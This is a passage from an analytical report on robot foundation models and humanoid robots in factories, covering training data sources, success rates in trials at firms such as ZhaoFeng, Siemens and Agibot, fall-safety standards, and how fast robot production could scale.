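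Xiaomi got around the shortage of robots by using handheld grippers. A person carries a gripper much like a robot's, fitted with a camera, and does ordinary tasks with it in homes, shops, offices and factories. Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings from many people this way. A vision-language model then took about two weeks to describe what happened in every clip. To adapt the model trained on these recordings to real arms, Xiaomi still had to add over 7,200 hours of its own robot recordings.

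Video of people is cheaper still, because those filmed may be doing chores they would have done anyway. Леви writes in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that Figure collects such video from more than 86,000 people a week through a phone app and wearable cameras. The collection, called Index, grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day, so every two days it adds as much as Xiaomi's entire collection. Processing the video is expensive, though. 华尔街见闻 reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that Figure has committed 3.5 billion dollars to computing for Helix.

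| Source | What an hour of data takes | Reported volume | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An operator and a robot | About 10,000 hours for π0 | Variety of places and tasks |
| Handheld grippers | A person, but no robot | Over 100,000 hours at Xiaomi | The robot's own arms and joints |
| Video of people | A person with a camera | About 50,000 new hours a day at Figure | Robot commands |
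| Simulation | Computing, once people have built the scenes | 7.2 million simulated movements for the model Qwen-VLA | Accurate friction and soft materials |
| The robot's own attempts | A robot, and people to reset, mark and correct | Part of the training data for π0.7 | Tasks the robot cannot yet attempt |

Human video seems to work best for skills where the robot's body matters less. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned from human video alone to walk through cluttered rooms, following spoken or written instructions. Simulation has worked well for teaching balance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network for whole-body movement that learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion data and from practice in simulation, and that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Contact between a foot and the floor is fairly simple to simulate, and much easier than contact between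 a cable and a clip.

### Contact forces

Assembly depends on how hard the parts press on each other, which cameras are bad at measuring. As an invented example, suppose an arm and the part it holds act like a spring that pushes back with 20 newtons per millimetre. Pressing half a millimetre too far adds 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, which may be enough to bend a connector pin. π0.7 shrinks each camera image to 448 pixels across. If the image shows 45 centimetres of bench, half a millimetre is half a pixel. A wrist camera shows finer detail because it is closer, but the part often hides the point of contact.

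Timing makes this harder. π0.7's robots carry out 15 to 25 commands per chunk, so they move for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds between plans. A part can jam and break in less time than that. A conventional controller corrects the motion hundreds of times in the same interval. Engineers can put a fast force controller underneath a slow model, but someone has to design that controller for the task.

Teleoperated recordings contain some information about force. π0.7's arms use a simple position controller that pushes harder the further the arm is from its target, so an operator can press on a surface by aiming at a point just beneath it. The recording contains both the target and the position the arm actually reached, and a model can learn from the difference. However, what the model learns depends on how stiff that particular arm is, and friction in the joints makes the difference a less precise indication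 of force.

The cheaper sources of training data are growing fastest, but they contain the least information about contact. A person with a handheld gripper feels every bump through the handle and adjusts to it, but the camera records only the resulting movement. With ordinary video, developers have to estimate even the movement. A simulator calculates every force, but from simplified models of friction and bending. Only robots can record the real forces on the machine that will do the job, and only if they have force sensors.

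### Shirts, printers and unmade beds

The best recent results come from household and office tasks, and the companies that built the models ran the tests themselves.

Ai and colleagues tested whether a skill could be transferred from one robot to another. They had recorded laundry folding mostly on pairs of light arms, and never on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. Without further training, their model π0.7 folded shirts on the industrial arms with a success rate of 80%. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation but had not used these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The operators would presumably have improved after a few days, so the result shows only that the model does about as well as experts who are new to the arms. If this holds for other tasks, factories could record demonstrations on cheap arms and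 use them on strong ones.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could when a person gave it step-by-step instructions, such as "open the air fryer". The developers then used those instructions to train a version that did the job alone. Learning a new task this way is very close to what a general-purpose robot has to do.

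It is debatable how new the task was. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data included another robot opening an air fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside, which is much the same job. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data it is hard to establish what is truly new. Where the skill came from matters for forecasting, though it may not matter to a factory owner. A model that mostly recombines familiar tasks will do worse on jobs unlike anything in the recordings, most of which come from kitchens and bedrooms.

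To measure how much data a new task needs, Xiaomi's test used four tasks that did not appear in the company's own robot recordings: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer with paper and packing a box. Guo and colleagues gave their model 36 hours of demonstrations in total and ran 10 trials of each task. The model succeeded in 30 of the 40 trials (75%). Physical Intelligence's older π0.5, which they trained on the same tasks, succeeded in 16 of 40 (40%). With so few trials, the true gap could plausibly be from 15 to 55 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

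Nine hours of demonstrations per task is little time compared with months of integration, but a success rate of 75% is far below what a production line needs.

Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They had trained on these three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new. According to Infobae, Figure fixed the criteria and set aside the objects in advance, gave no credit for partial success and counted any safety intervention as a failure. To pass the living-room test, a robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy.

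The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A baseline model with the same design and task training, but without Index, succeeded in 9% of trials, or 8.3% in Леви's account. Blind scoring made it harder for the testers to favour one model. Because Figure changed only the pretraining, the test is good evidence that video of people can improve a robot's physical skills, which had been in doubt.

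Scoring whole tasks makes the robots look clumsier than they are. If the robot passed the living-room test 56% of the time and was equally likely to fail with each of 14 toys, it would have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time. The BMW job required about 99.7% per part and allowed 37 seconds for three parts, while the home test allowed a minute for one toy. A robot that succeeded at home by Figure's rules could still be far too slow and error-prone for the factory job.

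Performance drops on new tasks in simulation too. On RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's model completed 80.2% of simple tasks it had trained on, but 32.1% of longer tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. That was still more than double the best earlier score on the new combinations, 14.9%, and π0.5 scored 1.2%.

Industry also needs more than skill from robots. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* scores 324 robot models against 149 criteria, including safety, response time and the cost of integration. Even the highest-rated models meet only a fraction of these criteria.

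### The dispute over data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots have far less data to learn from than language models do. As a rough comparison, if a large language model trains on ten trillion words, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 76,000 years to read them all. That is nearly 7,000 times as long as Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of data, which amount to about 11 years.

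It is more useful to measure how quickly a robot's performance improves with data than to compare hours of handling objects with hours of reading. The two are not really comparable, and a robot may need fewer hours. Guo and colleagues trained the same model on different amounts of handheld-gripper data, gave each version the same training on robots and tested it on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms. The model succeeded 26% of the time with no gripper data, 53% with about 2,500 hours and 75% with about 20,000 hours. The success rate was still rising, and they see no sign of saturation.

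The success rate is rising too slowly for robots to reach factory reliability through pretraining alone. As the data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, or about a fifth per doubling. If that trend continued, cutting failures to 1% would take another 15 doublings, or about 650 million hours of data. At its present rate, Figure would need about 35 years to film that much. This estimate extrapolates far beyond a short trend, and larger models or better methods could change it. But it suggests that Goldberg's gap is a real obstacle to this approach.

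Robots can also collect data while they work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how companies that use its models collect demonstrations, train on them, test on the robot and use the failures to choose what to record next. Practice targets the mistakes a robot actually makes, so it should need much less data than general pretraining. If each round halved the failure rate, as roughly happened on the hardest tasks tested by Amin and colleagues, five rounds would reduce it from 25% to below 1%. That pace may not last, because rare failures take longer to find, as the makers of self-driving cars discovered.

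Factories have an advantage over roads here because their tasks are short and repeat all day. Collecting 100 examples of a failure that happens once in 100 attempts takes 10,000 attempts, which one robot could complete in about ten days at 84 seconds each. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to stop robots from learning any particular factory job. It is a bigger obstacle to general-purpose robots, because changing jobs is still expensive if every new job takes weeks of supervised trial and error on a live production line.

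### The dispute over touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Baxter robot, objects to the kind of data used to train robots rather than the amount. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which current training mostly leaves out. The difficulty of buttoning a coat with numb fingers, even with the buttons in plain sight, is some evidence for this. If he is right, more video will teach robots where hands move but not how they handle an object once they touch it.

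Robots can already do many manual tasks without a sense of touch, which is the main evidence against the view that they need one. The model π0.7 receives camera images and joint positions and controls robots with simple grippers, yet it can slice courgettes, build cardboard boxes and operate an espresso machine. Ten human operators using the same grippers folded shirts at the same success rate as the model. This fits Binder's view that control holds robots back more than hardware does. The start-up Almond, which wants its two-armed robot Axol to build itself, worked with Physical Intelligence's model for four days, after which an Axol could remove the rough edges from spacers that go into other Axols. This task involves contact, but the short video of it doesn't show how often the robot fails.

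Most of these tasks, however, leave room for small errors. Cloth and cardboard give way when a gripper presses too hard, and a shirt that is a centimetre out still counts as folded. Rigid parts with tight clearances leave less room for error, and engineers have tended to add touch or force sensors for them, as they did for the machined pegs and the motor cables. Figure has put touch sensors in its newest robot hands and feeds their signals to the network. The company says these sensors and cameras in the palms let the robot pick out single pills. But The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts for its dishwasher demonstration with the same model.

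Brooks therefore seems to be wrong about many household and packing tasks, if his argument covers those, but may well be right about much of assembly. Assembly matters more for robots that build robots, since gearboxes, motors and connectors are full of rigid parts that have to fit closely. If he is right about assembly, much of the data companies are now collecting fastest is of limited use for it, and they would need to collect new data with touch-sensing robots, at a cost closer to that of teleoperation. Touch would not be a permanent barrier, though, because factories can buy sensors. Researchers could test whether Brooks is right with a comparison like Figure's of 56% with 9%, by training two copies of a model on the same close-fitting assembly tasks, giving only one of them the fingertip signals, and counting the jammed parts.

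## What happens when these robots are put to work in factories?

Robot makers reported success rates of both 98% and 99.99% from factory floors in 2026. A robot that makes one attempt every 40 seconds makes 720 in an eight-hour shift. At 98%, it fails about 14 times per shift, though it can look flawless in a short video. At 99.99%, it fails about once in 14 shifts.

### What a success rate costs

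Failures add up faster when a job has many steps. If a robot completes each step with probability $p$, and the steps don't affect each other, its chance of completing all $n$ steps is:

$$P = p^n$$

| Success rate per step | Failures in 720 attempts | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 14.4 | 67% |
| 99% | 7.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.7 | 98% |
| 99.99% | 0.07 | 99.8% |

To finish 99% of its 20-step jobs, a robot can fail at only about one step in 2,000. Loading a machine takes few steps and assembling a product can take dozens, which helps explain why companies have started with loading.

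The formula overstates the failure rate of a robot that can detect a failed step and repeat it. If a robot that succeeds at 98% of steps detected every failure, and its second try were as good as its first, it would fail at only one step in 2,500 after one retry. Second tries are often worse, because the bent part or blocked camera that caused the first failure is usually still there.

The time lost to each failure can matter more than the number of failures. A robot that drops a part and picks up another loses one 40-second cycle, so 14 failures in a shift take up about nine minutes. If each failure instead jams a machine for ten minutes, the line loses two hours and 20 minutes.

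Failures also limit how many robots one person can look after. Fifteen robots with a 98% success rate together fail 216 times in a shift, or once every 2 minutes 13 seconds. A person who needs one minute to clear each failure would spend 45% of the shift doing so, and one who needs two minutes would spend 90%.

The success rate of Xiaomi's humanoid at a nut-loading station in its car factory rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months, compared with about 99% for human workers, according to Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*. The robot therefore fails about twice as often as the workers do. Its failure rate halved about every seven and a half weeks. At that pace it would reach 99.99% success in another 13 months, though rarer failures usually take longer to find and fix. Xiaomi did not say how much help the robot needed or give a cycle time, so the robot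 could be too slow to be useful.

### Packing bags at Siemens

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes Siemens's attempt to teach a VLA one packing job at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to pick a transparent bag containing a manual and a connector cable from a pile of similar bags, then fit it into the space left in a cardboard box that already held the product. Nothing could stick up above the product, because the box had to close flat.

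The team used two standard industrial arms with two-finger grippers, controlled by Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They first built a copy of the workstation in a laboratory and recorded about 900 demonstrations by teleoperation. A person doing this job shakes the bag so that its contents drop to the bottom, then curls it to fit the gap. The operators could not do either movement consistently through the robot. Shaking was also hard for the model to learn, since π0.5 has no memory and cannot track how many times it has shaken the bag. The team instead had one arm lift the bag to let the contents settle, and the other push in whatever stuck out and press the bag flat.

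They then had about two weeks in the factory. In the first round of recording, they made the job easier by putting fewer bags in the bin, with the contents of each bag already on one side and every bag lying where the gripper could reach it safely. They removed these aids over the next two rounds, and moved on from a round only when the robot succeeded at least 70% of the time. They also recorded 242 examples of recovering from mistakes, such as picking up two bags at once. In all, they collected 2,535 demonstrations on site, which took about ten hours of recording.

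The final tests used bins of 30 randomly placed bags, with a limit of one minute per bag. The success rates "did not meet expectations", according to Zhu and colleagues, who sorted the failures in the two hardest trials by type. Some attempts failed in more than one way:

| What went wrong | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Contents of the bag stayed on top of the product | 65% |
| The robot picked up several bags | 23% |
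| The bag did not go fully into the box | 15% |
| The robot gripped the bag badly or missed it | 15% |

Recording the demonstrations was quick, but much of the work was in preparing the equipment. The team printed special fingertips, added light panels, installed fixtures to hold the box and bin still, and put a lot of effort into making the teleoperation smooth and safe. Most of these jobs would be familiar to a conventional integrator. A large share of the failures happened because the cameras had a poor view of the bag, and more demonstrations from the same cameras might not have helped much.

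The result is weaker evidence about what newer models could do. Two weeks is a short time, and π0.7 has a few seconds of memory, which π0.5 lacks. The team also had to stage its recovery examples by steering the robot into a failure and then out of it. They recommend letting an operator take over when the robot fails on its own, which is how Amin and colleagues trained π\*0.6.

Another test of an older model in industrial settings also went poorly. Li and Chen (2025), in *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications*, trained π0 further on their own tasks, and it succeeded at simple grasping about 60% of the time. In precise placing, its errors reached 2.2 centimetres and 12.4 degrees, while BMW's welding fixture allowed 5 millimetres.

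### What the research leaves out

The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, also from Siemens, looks at the same gap across 324 models. Its 149 criteria fall into eleven groups: adaptability, safety, collaboration with people, robustness, precision, real-time performance, cost and integration, explainability, perception, benchmarking, and data needs. A language model, GPT-5.1, read each paper and judged one criterion at a time, making 48,276 yes-or-no decisions. It was instructed to answer "no" unless the paper clearly supported a "yes".

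An expert independently judged three of the papers and agreed with 96.6% of the language model's decisions. High agreement was easy to reach because the expert accepted only 31 of the 447 criteria in those papers, so rejecting every criterion would have given 93% agreement. The language model missed about a quarter of the criteria that the expert accepted and rarely accepted one that the expert rejected, so the scores are probably somewhat too low.

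Even so, the scores are very low. The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria. The expert judged that π0 met only four. About three quarters of the papers met at least one criterion for adaptability, but only 3.4% did so for safety, 4.9% for real-time performance, and 7.1% for cost and integration. Four in five of the 324 papers contained something relevant to the criterion of reacting safely in real time, but only one met it. The pattern hardly changed from year to year.

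The survey is a better guide to what researchers neglect than to how well a robot would work. It gives a missing document the same weight as a missing safety function, and a factory can buy some of what the papers leave out, such as a laser scanner that stops the arm when someone approaches. A model that meets four criteria can still be useful, as the later versions of π0 were. But when a model's developers don't provide the other functions, integrators have to, and they are already in short supply.

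### Fifteen robots in a bearing factory

The best documented deployment of 2026 is at ZhaoFeng, a maker of wheel bearings in Hangzhou, China. ZhaoFeng and the robot company Leju formed a joint venture in October 2025, and a year later they announced that 15 of Leju's Kuavo humanoids were in routine use. Each robot bends down to take a part from a wire-mesh container, then carries it to the production line and sets it down. The robots handle more than ten types of part, with inner diameters of 80 to 120 millimetres.

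In 董 (2026), *“非人类员工”进汽车零部件工厂打工*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, ZhaoFeng's chairman recalls that he had expected to unpack the robots, charge them and start using them, like a phone. At first they fell over and could not hold the parts. The companies ran about 15,000 grasping trials while they adjusted the grip force and the model. A Leju executive says that reaching 95% is very easy in a controlled setting, but that people walking past, changes in the light and other disturbances make it difficult on a real factory floor.

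The robots now succeed 98% of the time and need up to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 seconds for a worker at the same station, according to 证券时报's *兆丰股份“新同事”*. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* puts the robots' range at 35 to 40 seconds and says that a fixed robot arm can do such a cycle in as little as 10. These figures give the following output, with no allowance for breaks, charging or repairs, and no failures by the worker or the fixed arm:

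| | Parts per hour | Parts per 8-hour shift | Parts per 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 40 seconds, 98% success | 88 | 706 | 2,117 |
| Humanoid, 35 seconds, 98% success | 101 | 806 | 2,419 |
| Worker, 15 seconds | 240 | 1,920 | 5,760 (three workers) |
| Fixed arm, 10 seconds | 360 | 2,880 | 8,640 |

A humanoid working around the clock would do slightly more in a day than one worker does in a shift. But most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to a McKinsey estimate cited in *Андроиды выходят на смену*, an overview by the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. A factory can avoid most of the time lost to charging by building battery-swapping stations.

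The companies also report about 1,000 hours of operation and more than 60,000 parts loaded. At 40 seconds each, 60,000 parts take 667 hours, or about two thirds of that time. The 1,000 hours must be the total for all 15 robots, because 15 robots running for 1,000 hours each would have had time to load 1.35 million parts.

Divided among 15 robots, 1,000 hours is 67 hours each. 证券时报 reports that they had been running for more than two months without a breakdown, so each robot averaged only about an hour a day. Leju expects to collect more than 40,000 records a month. If one record covers one loading cycle, each robot does about 89 cycles a day, which also takes about an hour at 40 seconds per cycle. Over two months, 60,000 parts come to about 1,000 a day for all 15 robots together, which one worker could load in a little over four hours.

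The figures show that the robots can do the job with few failures, but not that they have replaced much labour. They are also a weak test of durability, since 67 hours per robot is about eight shifts and the makers of conventional arms aim for at least 16,000 hours.

ZhaoFeng's chairman wants to cut the cycle from 40 seconds to 15 within a year, or even six months. At that speed, he expects the robots to pay for themselves in three to four years, based on the cost of the labour they replace. If the savings are proportional to output, robots that still took 40 seconds would need 8 to 11 years.

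In the meantime, the deployment also helps developers improve the robots. At a failure rate of 2%, 60,000 parts mean about 1,200 failures, and each one shows the developers something that did not happen in the laboratory. According to Leju's chief executive, a base model alone may succeed only 30% to 40% of the time. Developers then train it on a thousand hours or more of recordings from real robots at training sites, and a final few hundred hours raise the success rate to about 95%. Raising it further takes data from the production line. ZhaoFeng and Leju have donated their loading data to an open-source foundation, so other developers can also learn from it.

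Leju has also tried to make the robots easier to adapt to new tasks, which is what would make them general-purpose. Its engineers split the loading skill into more than 30 modules that they can recombine without writing low-level code. Leju says this has cut the development of a new skill from months to weeks, and that copying a finished skill to more robots now takes hours instead of days. Copying is an advantage over training people, because the 15,000 grasping trials only had to happen once. But developing a new skill still takes much longer than instruction or brief training would, and all 15 stations do the same kind of work.

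City News Service thinks the best market is small and medium-sized companies that often switch products, where people still load most machines by hand. It does not expect humanoids to take over wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production for at least eight years. If that is right, they will be limited mostly to loading, carrying and sorting until the mid-2030s.

### Work done and work promised

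The highest success rate comes from another Chinese company, Agibot. In June 2026, eight of its robots loaded, unloaded and moved products on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Vedomosti reports 64,828 operations over a 64-hour broadcast with a 99.99% success rate, which implies about six failures. Vedomosti attributes all the operations to one robot, but that robot would have had to finish one every 3.6 seconds. Eight robots sharing the work would each have had about 28 seconds per operation, which is more plausible.

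This is strong evidence that a learning robot can be reliable on a standardized line, where it handles the same product all day. But the trial lasted only a few days, the maker chose to broadcast it, and the Shanghai government describes it as "prototype validation". *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that a year earlier Agibot had sold two-armed robots on wheels to the car-parts maker Fulin for tens of millions of yuan, after a three-hour broadcast of them at work.

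Most other reported success rates are lower. Vedomosti lists about 98% for Digit, a warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, and 96% for Apptronik's Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz plants in Germany and Hungary. In another Siemens trial, in Erlangen, a wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid moved 60 containers an hour and ran on its own for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90%. At exactly 90%, it would have mishandled 48 containers in eight hours.

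Speed depends heavily on the task. In May 2026 Figure raced a robot against a person at placing packages barcode-down on a moving belt. In ten hours the robot handled 12,732 packages and the person 12,924, even though the person took breaks. A Vedomosti reporter saw the robot place two packages wrongly in five minutes, or about 2% of what it would have handled in that time, though five minutes is a tiny sample. Staff at a robot training centre in Liuzhou, China, told Reuters in August 2026 that their machines sorted boxes and packed products at about 20% of human speed. One machine there learned a job at one station but failed at the next, where the equipment, layout and lighting were slightly different.

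Figure's first pilot at BMW can be checked in the same way as ZhaoFeng's. If each of the 30,000 cars needed one 84-second loading cycle, the robots spent 700 hours loading, a little over half of the 1,250 hours they ran. BMW has since given their successor, Figure 03, the parts-sorting job in logistics at the same plant, according to TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026).

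The largest deployments are still only planned. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (May 2026) reports that the company Humanoid expects to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots at the German supplier's plants by 2032. The first robots are due to move boxes at one German site and undergo near-full-scale testing at another. The logistics company GXO has a similar but more conditional plan with Apptronik. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that new trials start in 2027 and that the rollout depends on meeting agreed targets for productivity and safety. GXO would pay for the robots as a service, which probably leaves Apptronik with more of the risk if the robots work badly.

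Tesla has begun early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, and plans to ship robots to customers in 2027, mostly for industrial work at first (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Starting production is little evidence of how well the robots work in a factory. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, showed that company's Atlas robot preparing parts in a warehouse in March 2025. A senior Hyundai official has since said that Atlas is not yet in use on a large scale, according to Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume*.

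| Robot and site | Work done | Robots in place | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leju at ZhaoFeng | Over 60,000 parts loaded | 15 | 15-second cycle by late 2027 |
| Agibot at Longcheer | 64,828 operations in a June 2026 trial | 8 during the trial | Not stated |
| Figure at BMW | Parts loaded for over 30,000 cars | 2 in the 2025 pilot; number of successors not stated | Parts sorting for assembly |
| Humanoid at Schaeffler | Rollout only now starting | First phase runs December 2026 to June 2027 | 1,000 to 2,000 by 2032 |
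| Apptronik at GXO | Trials since 2024 | Not stated | Up to 1,000 over four years, if trials succeed |
| Atlas at Hyundai | Warehouse tests | Not in large-scale use | Warehouse work in Georgia from 2028 |
| Tesla Optimus | Early production of the robot | Not stated | First customer shipments in 2027 |

In several of these cases, the factory's owner also has a business interest in the robots. ZhaoFeng has a joint venture with Leju. Schaeffler signed a separate agreement to supply Humanoid with actuators, which move a robot's joints, and expects to sell at least a million of them. Hyundai owns the maker of Atlas, and Tesla makes its own robot. These companies have good reasons to use robots that don't yet save them money, because they earn from the robot business or want the data. An order from a factory with no such interest, and a second order after a year of use, would be much better evidence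 that the robots pay for themselves.

The number of humanoids in place is also small. Antena 3 reports, citing the industry body IFR, that buyers worldwide took only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them to collect training data. Factories installed 603,000 conventional industrial robots that year. Carmakers that test humanoids usually have fewer than ten. If Humanoid and Apptronik both meet their highest targets, they will have placed 3,000 robots by 2032, about 0.5% of the number of conventional robots installed in 2025.

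### What happened to Baxter

Factories could already buy a cheap, flexible robot in 2012, when Rethink Robotics launched Baxter for $22,000. It had two arms, cameras and a screen showing a pair of animated eyes. A worker could guide its wrist to an object and show it where to put the object down. Springs in the joints made the arms give way when they bumped into someone, so Baxter could often work without a safety fence.

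Baxter sold far fewer units than Rethink had hoped, and many went to universities instead of factories. The springs that made it safe also made it less precise, and it was slow. Rethink released a more accurate one-armed robot, Sawyer, in 2015, but closed in October 2018. Meanwhile, the Danish company Universal Robots built a large business selling simpler arms that were also easy to program and could return to a position much more accurately.

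Baxter's main problem was probably that it could do too few jobs well enough, not its price. Spread over three years of single shifts, or about 6,000 hours, 22,000 dollars comes to 3.67 dollars an hour. Even at a third of a worker's speed, Baxter would have cost about 11 dollars for each hour of human work it replaced, before repairs, fixtures and supervision. That is less than American factories pay workers. But making a robot easy to switch to a new job helps little if it can't do that job either.

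This is a warning for today's humanoids, which are also slower than people and depend on frequent product changes to make up for it. But a learned controller can use camera images to correct each movement, so an imprecise arm does less harm than it did on Baxter, which mostly repeated what a worker had shown it, with limited help from its cameras. Developers can also use one robot's failures to improve all the others. At ZhaoFeng, the result is a 98% success rate on varied parts. Whether that is enough will depend on the cycle time, since customers were not willing to wait for Baxter.

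### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Safety standards for machinery mostly assume that a stopped machine is safe. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, allows two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. On a fixed arm, brakes hold the joints in place when the power goes off. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so a category 0 stop makes it fall over.

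A fall can be dangerous. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall tipped over from its feet, its head would reach the floor at:

$$v = \sqrt{3gh} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.7} \approx 7 \text{ metres per second}$$

A real robot would fold at the knees and land at less than 7 metres a second. But 7 metres a second is 28 times the speed limit for a programmer moving a conventional arm while standing near it, which is 250 millimetres a second.

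ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, gives factories two main ways to let people and moving robots share space without a fence. One is to limit the robot's force and speed so that any contact is too light to injure anyone. Baxter worked this way, but it does not help when a 70-kilogram machine topples onto someone. The other is to keep enough distance between the robot and people that it can stop before anyone reaches it.

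A legged robot that may fall must be kept farther from people, as a simplified example shows. Safety calculations usually assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot needs half a second to detect the person and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres. If the robot moves 0.3 metres in that time, the two have to start at least 1.1 metres apart. If the robot may then fall, its height of 1.7 metres must be added, which raises the distance to 2.8 metres, even if the person stops walking as soon as the robot starts to fall. The clear area needed around the robot grows from 3.8 to about 25 square metres. Few assembly lines have that much room between stations, so a legged robot often needs a cell of its own, and the factory loses much of the benefit of a machine that fits into workplaces built for people.

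A category 1 stop could solve part of the problem by letting the robot sit or kneel before the power goes off. This requires a working balance system, and the fault that triggered the stop may be in that system. The manufacturer would have to show that the balance system hardly ever fails. A common requirement for robot safety functions, performance level d in the standard ISO 13849-1, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Proving this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. Fifteen robots running day and night would need 23 years to complete those hours.

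Engineers normally avoid such tests by building safety functions from simple, duplicated parts whose failure rates they know. A certified scanner and controller can stop an arm whatever the neural network commands, so the network does not have to meet the standard. Balance is much harder to separate from the rest of a legged robot in this way, because it takes fast software and most of the joints. In 2025 a working group at ISO, the international standards body, began drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively.

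Many makers have chosen wheels in the meantime. A robot on a wide, heavy base stays upright when the power goes off, so only its arms need brakes. The robots Fulin bought have wheels, and so do the platforms Humanoid is buying actuators for. Apptronik offers Apollo with either legs or wheels.

Robots on wheels still have to limit their speed near people. If ZhaoFeng's robots cut their cycle from 40 seconds to 15 by making every movement faster, their moving arms would carry about seven times as much kinetic energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. They could save some of the time by pausing less, which adds no danger. The rest would have to come from faster arms, and the factory may then have to put back the fence between the robots and its workers.

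## How fast could robot production grow with people running the factories?

If developers solved the problems of speed, reliability and safety tomorrow, they could copy the new software to existing robots within days. But there are probably fewer than 100,000 humanoids in the world, and building more requires factories and parts. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how long it would take to build more, assuming that people still manage, build and staff the factories.

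Their starting point is the number of robots of each type that factories made in 2025, and the time output took to double on the trend since 2022:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months |
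| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 42 months |

Arms do most of the robot work in factories, and their production is growing the slowest. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, up from just over 600,000 in 2025. At that rate, annual installations would take almost ten years to double.

China's statistics bureau counts far more machines than the IFR does. It recorded 635,056 industrial robots made in China in the first seven months of 2026, according to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, nearly as many as the IFR expects factories worldwide to install in the whole year. The bureau presumably includes simpler machines that the IFR leaves out, so growth rates are reliable only when calculated from a single series.

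### The humanoid trend

Humanoid output is growing fastest, but from almost nothing. If it kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière think the current pace is probably an anomaly. Doubling is much easier when output is small, since a maker can go from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand by adding workbenches and ordering more from the same suppliers. Going from 500,000 to a million requires new factories for the robots and some of their parts.

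Most demand for humanoids also comes from outside manufacturing. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went into entertainment, research or the recording of training data, and only 13% into manufacturing, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), which uses the same firm's data, reports that parks, shops and other public places supplied most of the growth in the third quarter, while factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage. One Chinese theme park operator expects to have about 1,000 robots by the end of the year. The number of theme parks is limited, and growth in sales to them is weak evidence of how many robots a car plant will want.

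The trend still provides some evidence. Makers have not yet needed to invest much in automated production lines, so they could speed up if factories start placing large orders. Quadrupeds are a better guide, because their makers already sell tens of thousands a year for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese companies have cut prices to more than 90% below Boston Dynamics' prices, and the cheapest quadrupeds now cost about $1,600.

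### What counts as a humanoid

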